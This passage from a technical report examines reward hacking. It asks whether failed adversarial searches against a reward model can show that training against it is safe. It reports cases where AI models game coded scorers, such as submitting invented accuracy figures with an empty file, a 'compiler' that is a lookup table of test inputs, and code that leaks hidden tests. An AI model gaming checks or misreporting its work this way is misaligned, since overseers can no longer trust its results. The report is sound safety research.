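The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). The $\alpha$ terms describe the initial gains and the $\beta$ terms the eventual losses. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that $d$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The team chose this curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The curve still fit, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

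One of their examples shows the process on a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Out of ten answers, the reward model gave the highest score to "A sponge". Out of 100, the highest score went to a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The tornado answer's gold score was −0.34, and the sponge's was 0.48. The tornado answer is an exploit by the looser criterion of Bukharin and colleagues, but it falls far short of the stricter one because its gold score is only about a third of a standard deviation below average. Out of 30,000 answers, the winner was a sentence about potholes with a higher gold score than the sponge's. A few prompts can therefore be misleading about the average effect of more pressure.

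Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, and that it also used more before the gold score began to fall. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare pressure between methods. A policy can change in many ways that don't affect its score, and a very small change can matter a lot if it is in the right direction. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar finding in robotics, where policies trained on different reward signals ended up at nearly the same distance from the initial policy but performed differently.

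The inequality for the exploit rate still holds, because it applies to any policy at a given KL divergence, however that policy was produced. But a best-of-$n$ search that reaches 8 nats may apply more pressure than a training run with the same KL divergence, so the developer's search may be stronger than its KL divergence suggests.

Proxy reward is another possible measure of pressure, and search and training looked more alike when Gao and colleagues used it. A developer can also use it to check whether a search covered the kind of responses the policy now writes. If the best responses in the search scored 3 on average, and the policy in training now averages 5, the judge has seen few if any responses that score as highly as the policy's current ones, so the null result provides little evidence about them. A search that reached a score of 5 would not prove safety either, because different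 kinds of response can get the same score.

In these experiments, for a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold score, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Overoptimisation since 2022

Later work has found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds the pattern when a policy's reward comes from a checklist. In its medical run, the proxy reward kept rising to 72%, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600.

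Raychev and colleagues studied generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and pick the better one. Some wrote out their reasoning first, while others gave only a verdict. A larger model, trained on Reddit votes for stories, served as the gold standard. The reasoning models agreed with it more often on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only models produced policies with higher peak ratings from the gold standard in seven of eight matched comparisons.

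This matters for the developer because random sampling also tests a reward model on a fixed distribution, and a reward model that does better on such a test can do worse in training. The two groups of reward models also differed in how Raychev and colleagues trained them, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model, which agreed with the Reddit votes 79% of the time, is an imperfect stand-in for human readers.

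Which of two reward models a developer prefers can depend on how long training runs. One policy trained with a reasoning reward model reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Another, trained with an off-the-shelf reward model, peaked lower but was at 542 by the same step.

How much pressure a reward model can bear also depends on how much data it learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

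$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, more movement brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, roughly doubles $\ln M$, from 6.4 to 12.6. So 500 times as much data would justify only about twice as much movement.

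The formula fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments well, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. But it gives only the scaling, and the theory behind it assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution. They also didn't train any policies. They selected from, or reweighted, up to 8,192 samples per prompt, which corresponds to about 8 nats. The formula is a reason to be more suspicious of a null result when the reward model was trained on little data and the planned run is long, but a developer can't use it to work out where exploits begin.

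### Where a search can go further than training

A search has some advantages of its own. It can drop the KL penalty, as Zhang and colleagues did when their attackers produced high-scoring gibberish. It can use the reward model's gradients, which ordinary policy training does not. It can start from a language model trained to write bad responses, and it can concentrate on the prompts where the reward model looks weakest. Nobody has to deploy the attacking policy, so it doesn't matter if it loses the ability to write anything useful.

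A search's most important advantage over training is probably its objective. Training rewards any response with a high score, and because many of those responses are good, much of the pressure goes into real improvement. A search can be designed to reward only responses that score highly and seem bad. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the attacker that directly targeted exploits succeeded on every test prompt, while prolonged ordinary training rarely led to exploits.

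If a search like that finds nothing, the developer has a decent argument that training, which isn't looking for exploits, won't find any either. But even an unconstrained optimiser follows a particular path, and it can miss exploits that training would find. An attacker without a KL penalty may drift into gibberish early and never try the fluent, slightly misleading answers that a penalised policy would reach. Adv-RM also steers away from exploits that fool both of its reward models, which ordinary training has no reason to avoid.

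A search can be stronger than training overall and still be worse at finding the exploits that training would find, so the two have to be compared for each kind of exploit. An unpenalised attack is clearly the harder test for gibberish, but long ordinary training may be harder for flattery or confident errors, which already occur in the starting policy's normal writing.

### A matched test

The most direct way to match the pressure of training is to rehearse the training run. The developer freezes the reward model, trains a disposable copy of the starting policy exactly as planned, and has the judge inspect its responses during training. The Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduced was a test of this kind, in which a new agent learned from a frozen reward model. A rehearsal applies the same pressure as the real run by the same method, so the developer doesn't need to work out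 how to convert samples into nats.

A rehearsal only works if it matches the real training run in the ways that matter. It should use as many prompts, drawn from the same distribution, since an exploit may depend on a rare prompt. It should also begin from the same starting policy, since a less capable one might not be able to write the same exploits. The KL penalty, learning rate and maximum response length should be the same. The length limit can matter, since one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks failed when they cut its responses short.

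The comparison depends partly on the number of training steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training policies against several generative reward models without restrictions on answer format. Two of the reward models were giving perfect scores within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on mathematics tests dropped to near zero. A third run progressed smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed. One trick was to attempt the given problem and then append a different, already solved problem, which the reward model accepted as a correct answer.

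A 300-step rehearsal would have exposed the first two reward models but not the third. That would have been fine if the developer had planned to train for 300 steps, but not for 500. Rehearsing for longer than the planned run would make sense, because a collapse shortly after the planned end would suggest that the run has little safety margin.

The comparison also depends on tools. A policy that can run code during training can test whether a hard-coded answer passes. An attacker that can only write text would have to guess, so it might miss an exploit that the policy finds easily.

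Training depends on random choices, such as which responses the policy samples, so even a perfectly matched rehearsal shows only one of the possible outcomes. Exploits took hold in a third of Lyu and colleagues' main runs. If a third of all runs with a given setup went wrong, a single rehearsal would miss the problem two times in three. The developer would need eight rehearsals, each with a new random seed, to get the chance of missing it below 5%. Ten clean rehearsals would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the probability that the real run goes wrong.

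Few developers will pay for ten copies of an expensive training run. They could test with a smaller policy or fewer steps, but then the test would no longer match the real run, and they would again have to argue about how many more exploits the policy could find there. The same problem arises if they test at full scale and then extend the run, weaken the KL penalty or give the policy a new tool.

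## Do stronger optimizers find exploits that weaker searches miss?

A developer might build an attacking policy from last year's language model, find no exploits, and then train this year's larger model against the same reward model. The new policy may be able to write exploits that the attacker could not, so the earlier null result may not apply to it.

The argument that stronger optimizers find exploits that weaker searches miss has four premises. The reward model scores some bad responses too highly. A more capable optimizer can produce a wider range of responses, including more of these bad ones. Training for proxy reward favours the errors that raise the score most. Developers find and patch the easy exploits first, so those that remain are harder to reach or recognise. If all four premises are true, a weak search that finds no exploits doesn't show that a stronger optimizer would find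 none.

That conclusion is weaker than a prediction that the stronger optimizer will find an exploit. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 45% chance that the reward model has an exploit the old attacker could reach, a 45% chance that it has only exploits that require a stronger model, and a 10% chance that it has none. If an exploit is within the old attacker's reach, the search finds one 90% of the time, and it never reports a false one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a policy no stronger than the attacker could reach an exploit falls from 45% to 8%. For a stronger policy, the chance falls only from 90% to 83%.

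### Are the premises true?

Reward models make errors. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight public reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one "hacked". Depending on the model, the good response scored higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. In the hedge-stripping category, the figure for one model was only 21%. These errors meet the looser criterion for an exploit, but the test doesn't show which of them a training run would reach.

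A language model gives almost any string of tokens some probability, so in the premise about kinds of response, "can produce" has to mean "produces often enough for training to reinforce". Capability hardly matters for an exploit like repeating the question, but it matters more when an exploit takes skill, such as writing a convincing proof with a hidden flaw, or when the policy has to work out what the scorer checks.

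*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives some evidence of a threshold in a coding environment. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hack rate of only 8% by the end of training. It also scored 0.10 on a measure of how well a model understands what its evaluator rewards, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.82. Versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than base models of the same size, so size was not the only factor.

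However, a capable policy may not use the full range of outputs it can produce. In one story-writing run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line.

Selection for a high score does favour errors, but this alone doesn't make the responses bad. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the proxy reward is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward $s$ is

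$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true rewards, a response that scores 5 has an expected true reward of 4, and one that scores 10 has an expected true reward of 8. The expected error doubles from 1 to 2, but the expected true reward still rises. For true reward to fall, errors must behave differently among the unusual responses that strong selection reaches. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think failures like this caused most of the decline in their gold scores.

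The premise about patching applies to a reward model that has been through several rounds of attack and repair, such as the one that Adv-RM could no longer exploit. It doesn't apply to the running example, because the developer found no exploits to patch.

### Harder to find or harder to judge

People often say that stronger optimizers find "subtler" exploits, which can mean exploits that are harder to find or harder to recognize. An exploit may be hard to find because few searches produce it, like a secret password that earns a high score. Or it may be hard to recognize because readers accept it, as they might accept a fluent argument for a false conclusion. A stronger attacker helps find the first kind but doesn't help recognize the second, which requires a better judge.

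*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varies only how hard an exploit is to find. Models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. At the easiest of six levels the file was in plain view, and at the hardest it was encrypted and hidden among many folders. The hack rate fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, cheated in all 30 attempts at the easiest level and in none of the 30 at each of the other levels. A developer who searched with only these two models could remove the visible file, search again and find nothing, even if a slightly better-hidden copy remained.

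*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides the best evidence on judging. The researchers gave coding agents problems where they could cheat by hard-coding answers or editing the tests, then asked several language models to spot the cheating. On problems with sound tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases, GPT-4o missed one and GPT-5 missed none. On problems with faulty or arbitrary tests, where people could disagree about what counted as cheating, each of the three missed two.

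Stronger judges helped when the standard was clear, although the set contained only 12 confirmed cases. People mainly reviewed solutions that an automated method had already flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would probably not appear in these figures.

A strong optimizer can also produce good responses that look bad. Dharna and colleagues describe a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. The final result of a Go game can settle whether such a move was good, but many questions that people ask language models have no comparable check. A judge of a much stronger policy may therefore reject more good responses as well as accept more bad ones.

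### Size, training time and control

"Stronger" is also ambiguous, since a policy can train for more steps, start from a more capable model, or have more actions available, such as running code. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied several of these separately. They trained policies on nine flawed reward functions in four simulated settings: road traffic, a Covid outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote both the flawed and the true rewards by hand.

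True reward fell in five of the nine cases as the policies were made 100 to 10,000 times larger, and in four of those five it dropped abruptly at a certain size. In one of these cases, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars instead of for short journey times. Small policies merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the passengers stuck. A developer who had tested only the small policies would have had little warning of this behavior.

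Different ways of making the optimizer stronger didn't always have the same effect. In the Atari game, larger policies did not lower true reward under either flawed reward, but longer training under one of them did, after proxy and true reward had both risen at first. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed about the same. A search using a policy as large as the planned one could therefore still miss an exploit that depends on more training or more precise actions.

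Pan and colleagues also found a case in which capability helped. In the Atari game, a flawed reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible led larger policies to fly better, survive longer and earn more points, which were the true reward. (Some policies did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

Their results depend on their choice of true reward. In the insulin experiment, larger policies reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was based on cost. They also chose the flaws, so the study can show that abrupt changes happen but not how common such changes are in reward models that developers have tried to make accurate.

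### Larger policies against learned reward models

Gao and colleagues tested policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against learned reward models and found that policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy wrote better responses from the start and gained less from training. It also had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps, so it wasn't approaching that peak faster.

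This surprised the team, who had thought a larger policy might overoptimize much sooner. The result held for two reward models, with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. But they tried only two policy sizes, one five times the other, which is a small range compared with Pan and colleagues'. They also warn that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold for policies that are.

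Raychev and colleagues later tested policies of four sizes against 4-billion-parameter reward models. With a reward model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies reached their best gold ratings near the end of the run, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. If the developer had rehearsed for 300 steps with the 4-billion-parameter policy, they would have stopped before its ratings declined, although the larger policy would have peaked 170 steps earlier.

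This pattern did not appear with a reward model that gave only a verdict. With that model, the largest policy kept improving until about step 450 and reached the highest rating in the main comparison. So a larger policy may find one reward model's weaknesses sooner, but not another's. With the reasoning reward model, the largest policy declined early but still had the highest peak. The results are not averages over repeated runs, and Raychev and colleagues say they can't identify the cause.

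### Exploit rates of finished models

Most recent comparisons test finished models on tasks with coded scorers, which are programs that run tests or check files. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, but they decline to infer from such figures that exploitation generally rises with scale.

That caution is justified, because the two models are the same size. The figures come from Thaman (2026). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through log files. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same initial training. V3 then learned mainly from example responses, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to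 18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman calls the comparison observational, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

In one task, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file. Thaman also counts actions such as editing the checker, which this report classes as tampering rather than exploits.

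| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but only o3 used exploits on the standard tasks. So a model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it cheats.

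The harder tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls in successful honest attempts instead of 12. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's rise from zero could be chance on its own, but a rise in all 13 models is very unlikely to be. A null result on easy tasks may therefore not hold on hard ones, even with the same optimizer.

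Other benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in exploitation over time across all developers, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that exploitation may have moved to harder problems than their benchmark includes.

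*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that built programs such as databases and compilers. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them, and the gap between the two pass rates measured exploitation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero, but more rounds of search did not remove the gap and in several settings made the worst cases worse. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the visible test inputs.

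A gap like this can come from poor programming as well as deliberate cheating, but for the developer's purposes both count as exploitation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human about 11 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

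METR's report is recent evidence that a frontier model can exploit coded scorers often enough to ruin a measurement, but it doesn't concern learned reward models. It also only weakly supports the idea that capability causes cheating, because METR believed the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and thinks prompts and task wording can affect cheating rates. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

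METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR might become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model could have learned to evade detection.

All these benchmarks measure what finished models tend to do, after their developers may have trained them not to cheat. They provide less evidence about what a policy would learn if a flawed reward model kept rewarding it for cheating. As evidence, a low exploit rate in a finished model is more like the developer's 10,000 random samples than a training run.

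### Do honest answers, searches and reward models keep up?

Stronger models also get better at honest work, which can reduce the advantage of an exploit. Suppose the reward model gives a weak policy's best honest answers a 4 and an exploit a 7, so training favours the exploit. If a stronger policy's honest answers score 8, training will favour those instead. But some exploits also improve with skill. If the stronger policy can argue for a false conclusion persuasively enough to score 9, training will favour the exploit again.

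This reply is more convincing for coded scorers, where a correct program that passes every test already has the highest possible score. A learned reward model may have no maximum score. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, gibberish scored about twice as high as GPT-5's answers, so honest writing would have needed to score about twice as high as those answers to match it.

Another reply is that searches improve along with policies. The developer can build the attacker from the starting policy, so the two begin with the same capability. Stronger optimizers are then a concern mainly when a developer reuses an old null result, searches with a smaller model to save money, or gives the trained policy more steps or tools than the attacker had. Model judges can improve too, but human readers don't get more capable with each generation of models.

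Larger reward models may also make fewer errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the losses from overoptimization shrank smoothly as reward models grew. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that when developers retrain the reward model over several rounds, gold scores are better with 160 million parameters than with 70 million.

A larger reward model isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. When the reward models gave only a verdict, the average of the policy's five best gold ratings rose from 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model to 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. When the reward models reasoned first, the average fell from 1,488 to 1,437. *HARVE* reports that a 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse on most kinds of exploit than 3-billion- and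 8-billion-parameter models from another family. Those models differed in training as well as size, so a developer can't assume that a larger off-the-shelf reward model is safer.

### Absolute or relative strength

For exploits that are hard to find, the policy's strength relative to the search probably matters most. If a new exploit becomes possible above some capability threshold, an attacker above that threshold could find it before training does. Absolute strength matters more when exploits are hard to judge. If both the attacker and the policy can write arguments that mislead every available reader, making the attacker as strong as the policy doesn't help.

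No published experiment appears to vary the strength of the search and the strength of the policy independently against the same learned reward models. A developer could do this with three sizes of model from one family. Models of each size would search for exploits in many reward models, some with planted flaws. The developer would then train policies of all three sizes on every reward model that passed, using the same prompts, tools and number of steps. People who knew about the planted flaws would check the policies' responses, because a weak judge might miss exploits.

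A developer could measure how often a policy exploits a reward model in which an attacker of a given size found no exploits. If the rate is higher whenever the policy is larger than the attacker, null results stop being reliable as policies get stronger. If the rate also rises when the attacker and policy grow together, matching their sizes isn't enough. Telling a 10% rate from a 30% rate with reasonable reliability would take about 60 such reward models for each combination of sizes, which is feasible with small models but not with the largest ones. The developer could then repeat the experiment with policies that train for longer or can run code, since a result for model size might not hold for either.

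## Can a failed search support a worst-case guarantee?

An attacker that matches the policy in size, tools and training time is still only one optimizer, and another may behave differently. If a guarantee covered every optimizer, the developer would not need to compare the attacker with the policy. Whether a failed search can help establish such a guarantee depends on what the guarantee covers.

Write $R_\theta(x,y)$ for the proxy reward of a response and $R^*(x,y)$ for its true reward. Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ and $J^*(\pi)$ be the averages of each when the policy $\pi$ answers the training prompts. An average-error claim limits the typical mistake on the starting policy's responses:

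$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_0}\big|R_\theta(x,y)-R^*(x,y)\big| \le \epsilon$$

A KL-budget claim covers every policy within $K$ nats of the starting policy. If such a policy has at least the starting policy's proxy reward, its true reward is at most $L$ lower:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le K \;\text{ and }\; J_\theta(\pi)\ge J_\theta(\pi_0) \;\Longrightarrow\; J^*(\pi)\ge J^*(\pi_0)-L$$

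A no-exploit claim covers every possible response. The developer fixes a high proxy reward $h$ and a low true reward $l$, and claims that

$$\text{no } (x,y) \text{ has } R_\theta(x,y)\ge h \;\text{ and }\; R^*(x,y)\le l$$

Random samples bear directly on an average-error claim, while KL-budget and no-exploit claims are worst-case claims.

### Why failed attempts can't rule out every exploit

Suppose a search scores a million responses to a prompt and finds no exploit. A second reward model could give every response the same score as the first, except for one bad response outside that million, which it overrates. The same search would try the same million responses on the second model and again find no exploit. This is true even of directed searches, which use earlier scores to choose each attempt, because those scores would be identical.

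A failed search can't rule out a single exploit. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so any search leaves some untested, and the exploit could be among them. The developer might in principle prove a guarantee from the reward model's weights, but the proof wouldn't use the failed attempts.

A failed search can support a worst-case guarantee with an extra assumption, the simplest being a restricted domain. If the policy may only choose from 500 fixed replies, and the prompts also come from a fixed list, the developer can score and judge every combination, so finding no exploit would show that none exists in that domain.

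Smoothness is another option. Suppose the amount by which the reward model overrates a response changes by at most $c$ when one token changes, and every possible response is within $r$ tokens of one that the developer has tested. Then

$$\text{largest overrating anywhere} \;\le\; \text{largest overrating found} + c\,r$$

This is a real worst-case guarantee from finitely many tests, but it is poorly suited to text. Even with $r$ as large as 10, covering all 100-token responses would take at least $10^{446}$ tests. And $c$ isn't small, because adding or removing "not" can turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. The reward model's scores can also change abruptly, as Lyu and colleagues found with worthless strings of the same kind.

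### Almost every reward model is hackable

There is also a mathematical reason to expect that a broad worst-case claim is false. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy reward and $J_2$ is the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$. The definition is relative to a set of policies, and the choice of set matters greatly.

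Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can be shifted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A language model that writes one response of limited length meets these assumptions if the whole response counts as a single action.

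A policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities, so a small shift in those probabilities changes the proxy reward by one weighted sum and the true reward by another. Unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some shift raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The boiled egg question shows how little error this takes:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
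|---|---|---|
| "About ten minutes" | 1 | 1 |
| "Boil it for a while" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The question repeated | 0 | 0 |

The reward model ranks the three responses correctly, so none of them is an exploit, even by the looser criterion of Bukharin and colleagues. But the reward model is still hackable, because it can give a worse policy a higher reward. A policy that gives the good answer 55% of the time and repeats the question 45% of the time has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.55. A policy that always gives the vague answer has a higher proxy reward, 0.6, but a lower true reward, 0.5.

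Hackability in this sense is therefore a property of pairs of policies, and a reward model can be hackable without giving any bad response a high score. But if the reward model ranks two responses to a prompt in the wrong order, it also misranks the two policies that give those responses and otherwise agree. It is then hackable, provided both policies are in the set.

Plausible restrictions on the policies don't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies with nearly the highest possible reward, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. It also applies to the set of policies within any positive KL budget, if the starting policy assigns every response a positive probability, because that set contains an open set too. So a KL-budget claim with $L=0$ is false for almost any learned reward model, however small the budget. Only claims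 that allow some loss ($L>0$) are worth investigating.

The result is different on a finite set of policies, where any true reward function has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both of the other rooms. The existence of an unhackable proxy doesn't show that a learned reward model is unhackable.

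Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows if reward models contain any error at all. The second is stronger than their theorem supports, because by that theorem both the harmless reward model in the egg example and a terrible one are hackable. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

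A developer should presume that the reward model prefers some worse policy to a better one, and no failed search should change that presumption. The open questions are whether training would reach such a policy and how much worse it would be.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to that question. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable only if the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The reward model in the egg example is not hackable in this sense, because its optimal policy always gives the good answer.

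### Low average error and a bad policy

The developer might hope to rule out that kind of failure by making the reward model very accurate. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this works. A policy's regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst, and the reward model's error is measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards. The paper calls a data distribution safe, for a given error $\epsilon$ and regret $L$, if fully optimizing any reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on that distribution produces a policy with regret below $L$.

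Their first result is that a distribution that gives every response some probability is always safe if the error is low enough. Similarly, when training penalizes leaving a reference policy, a low enough error guarantees that the trained policy beats the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best available under the penalty.

The difficulty is how low the error has to be. For a single prompt, if the least likely response has probability $m$, the error on any one response can be as large as $\epsilon/m$, so the guarantee needs

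$$\epsilon < mL$$

The paper's general bound has the same form with extra factors, and Fluri and colleagues show that it can't be loosened by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. If the starting policy repeats the question once in a billion responses and the developer wants regret below 0.1, the average error must be below one ten-billionth of the range of true rewards.

Random samples can't establish anything like that. Suppose the developer used all 10,000 samples on one prompt and the reward model scored every one perfectly. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 responses could still have errors as large as the whole range, so $\epsilon$ could be 0.0003. The guarantee would then hold only if every possible response had a probability above 0.3%, which means there could be at most 333 different responses.

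If the developer instead fixes the error in advance, many distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy's responses have a total probability below $\epsilon$ under it. A reward model can then score every other response correctly, wildly overrate those responses, and still have a small average error.

The same thing happens with a KL penalty. Suppose there are only two possible responses. The good answer about the egg has a proxy and true reward of 1, and a repetition of the question has a true reward of 0. As before, the best policy under the penalty weights each response by $\exp(R_\theta/\beta)$. For $\beta=0.1$, the table gives the proxy reward for a repetition at which repetitions would make up 90% of responses after training, cutting the average true reward from about 1 to 0.1.

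| Repetitions under the starting policy | Proxy reward needed to reach 90% | Average error before training | Chance that 10,000 samples miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.0019 | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 2.6 | 0.0000026 | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 3.3 | 0.0000000033 | 99.999% |

Making the repetition a thousand times rarer raises the score it needs by only 0.7 points, and lowers the average error by a factor of more than 700. So the rarest exploits can ruin training while doing the least damage to the reward model's measured accuracy. (The policy in the last row is 18 nats from the starting policy, so a hard limit on the KL divergence would have stopped it sooner than the penalty did.)

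Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for the standard method, in which the reward model learns from human comparisons and training has a KL penalty. The starting policy's distribution is unsafe if every prompt has some bad response that the policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect language models to meet this condition, since these models spread tiny probabilities over an enormous number of responses.

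In some settings no training distribution is safe. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose responses don't overlap, the responses of at least one must have a total probability of $\epsilon$ or less, whatever data the developer collects. The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and they can't all make up a large share of the training data. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, a thousand such styles would be enough to guarantee that at least one is this rare.

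These results cover every reward model with low average error, including ones that no realistic training process would produce. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A directed search has an advantage because it tests the developer's actual reward model. If an attacker has tried a thousand odd styles and the reward model scored every harmful answer low, that is evidence that it isn't one of the adversarial reward models in the proof. Average error alone could never provide that evidence, though the search doesn't cover styles nobody tried.

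### Small movements with large rewards

A tight KL budget stops a policy from producing mostly rare responses, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a case where training isn't useful even with a tiny budget. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examine how often very large errors occur under the starting policy.

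The answer depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed. The distribution of an error $X$ is heavy-tailed if $\Pr(X>t)$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\Pr(X>t)$ goes to infinity for every $a>0$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

A policy can raise the average proxy reward by about one point by producing responses that score at least $t$ with probability $1/t$. If $t$ is large, the policy behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the starting policy's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

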